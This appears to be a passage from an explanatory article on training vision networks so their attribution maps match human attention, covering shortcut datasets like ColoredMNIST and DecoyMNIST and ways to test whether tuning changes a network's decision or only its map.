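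Both test collections contain a planted shortcut. In ColoredMNIST, each digit has its own colour during training, and the colours are reversed in the test. An ordinary network got only 0.1 per cent right because it had learned the colours. With the generated maps, accuracy rose to 64.9 per cent. In DecoyMNIST, a grey patch at the edge of the picture reveals the digit during training. Accuracy rose from 52.8 to 96.2 per cent, slightly below the 97 to 99 per cent of three methods that rely on people for guidance.

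These maps still depend on human judgement, though not on people judging each picture. The prompt was just "digit", so a map shows where the digit is but not which part makes it a 7. For DecoyMNIST, the researchers already knew the shortcut and listed "corner patch" among the things to treat as background. For ColoredMNIST, they reduced each map to a thin band around the digit's outline to favour shape over colour. The rest of the judgement comes from what WeCLIP+ learned in training, and Yang and colleagues warn that its biases may carry over. If WeCLIP+ had learned to include the water when asked for a boat, every network trained on its maps would learn to do so too.

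### Testing the decision as well as the map

The main danger of this training is that a map may match where people look while the network's decision depends on something else. This matters most when people use the map to decide whether to trust an answer. *Co-Annotator* (2026), a system for the eye disease macular degeneration, trains a transformer's rollout map to match experts' gaze. If the network relied on a mark left by the camera, a map centred on the retina would make the error harder to notice.

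Testing the original and tuned networks on the same altered pictures can show whether tuning changed what the network relies on or only its map. Suppose the map moves from the grass to the dog after tuning, and replacing the grass with sand lowers the original network's confidence from 0.90 to 0.50. If the same change lowers the tuned network's confidence to 0.52, the tuned network still depends on the grass. If its confidence stays at 0.88 with the sand but falls sharply when the dog is replaced, it now relies on the dog, as its map indicates. Using another natural background also avoids the errors that masks can cause.

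Planting a shortcut gives an even clearer answer, because the experimenter knows what the network could be relying on. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) planted a tag correlated with one age group in images used to estimate bone age, then compared maps for images with and without the tag. To test map training, an experimenter could tune such a network on human maps and then add the tag to images of another age group. If the network's age estimate follows the tag while the map marks the bones, the map is misleading.

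The digit datasets show how easily this could happen. Yang and colleagues tested, among others, an older method that penalises gradients in areas people have marked as irrelevant. It reached 99.0 per cent on DecoyMNIST, where the shortcut occupies a separate area of the image, but only 0.1 per cent on ColoredMNIST, no better than the ordinary network. The penalty probably failed there because colour isn't confined to an area that people can mark.

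A quicker check is to apply an attribution method that the training did not use, such as occlusion, to the tuned network. If only the kind of map used in training has become more human-like, the training has probably changed little else. If both kinds have, that is encouraging, but the network may still rely on a shortcut that lies on the object itself.

Researchers can also train the decision directly. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) adds noise outside the object during training, so that the background becomes unreliable. Networks overfitted to the noise and became less accurate on normal pictures, but leaving the noise out of about half the training batches reduced this problem.

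The network in *EVA* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) receives a picture only through a few small glimpses, each with a sharp centre and a coarse surround, so parts that no glimpse covers can't affect its answer. Its gaze paths resemble people's, although it wasn't trained on human gaze. Convolutional features made the network more accurate but its gaze less human-like. Adding two components that steady its attention restored most of the likeness but slightly reduced accuracy.
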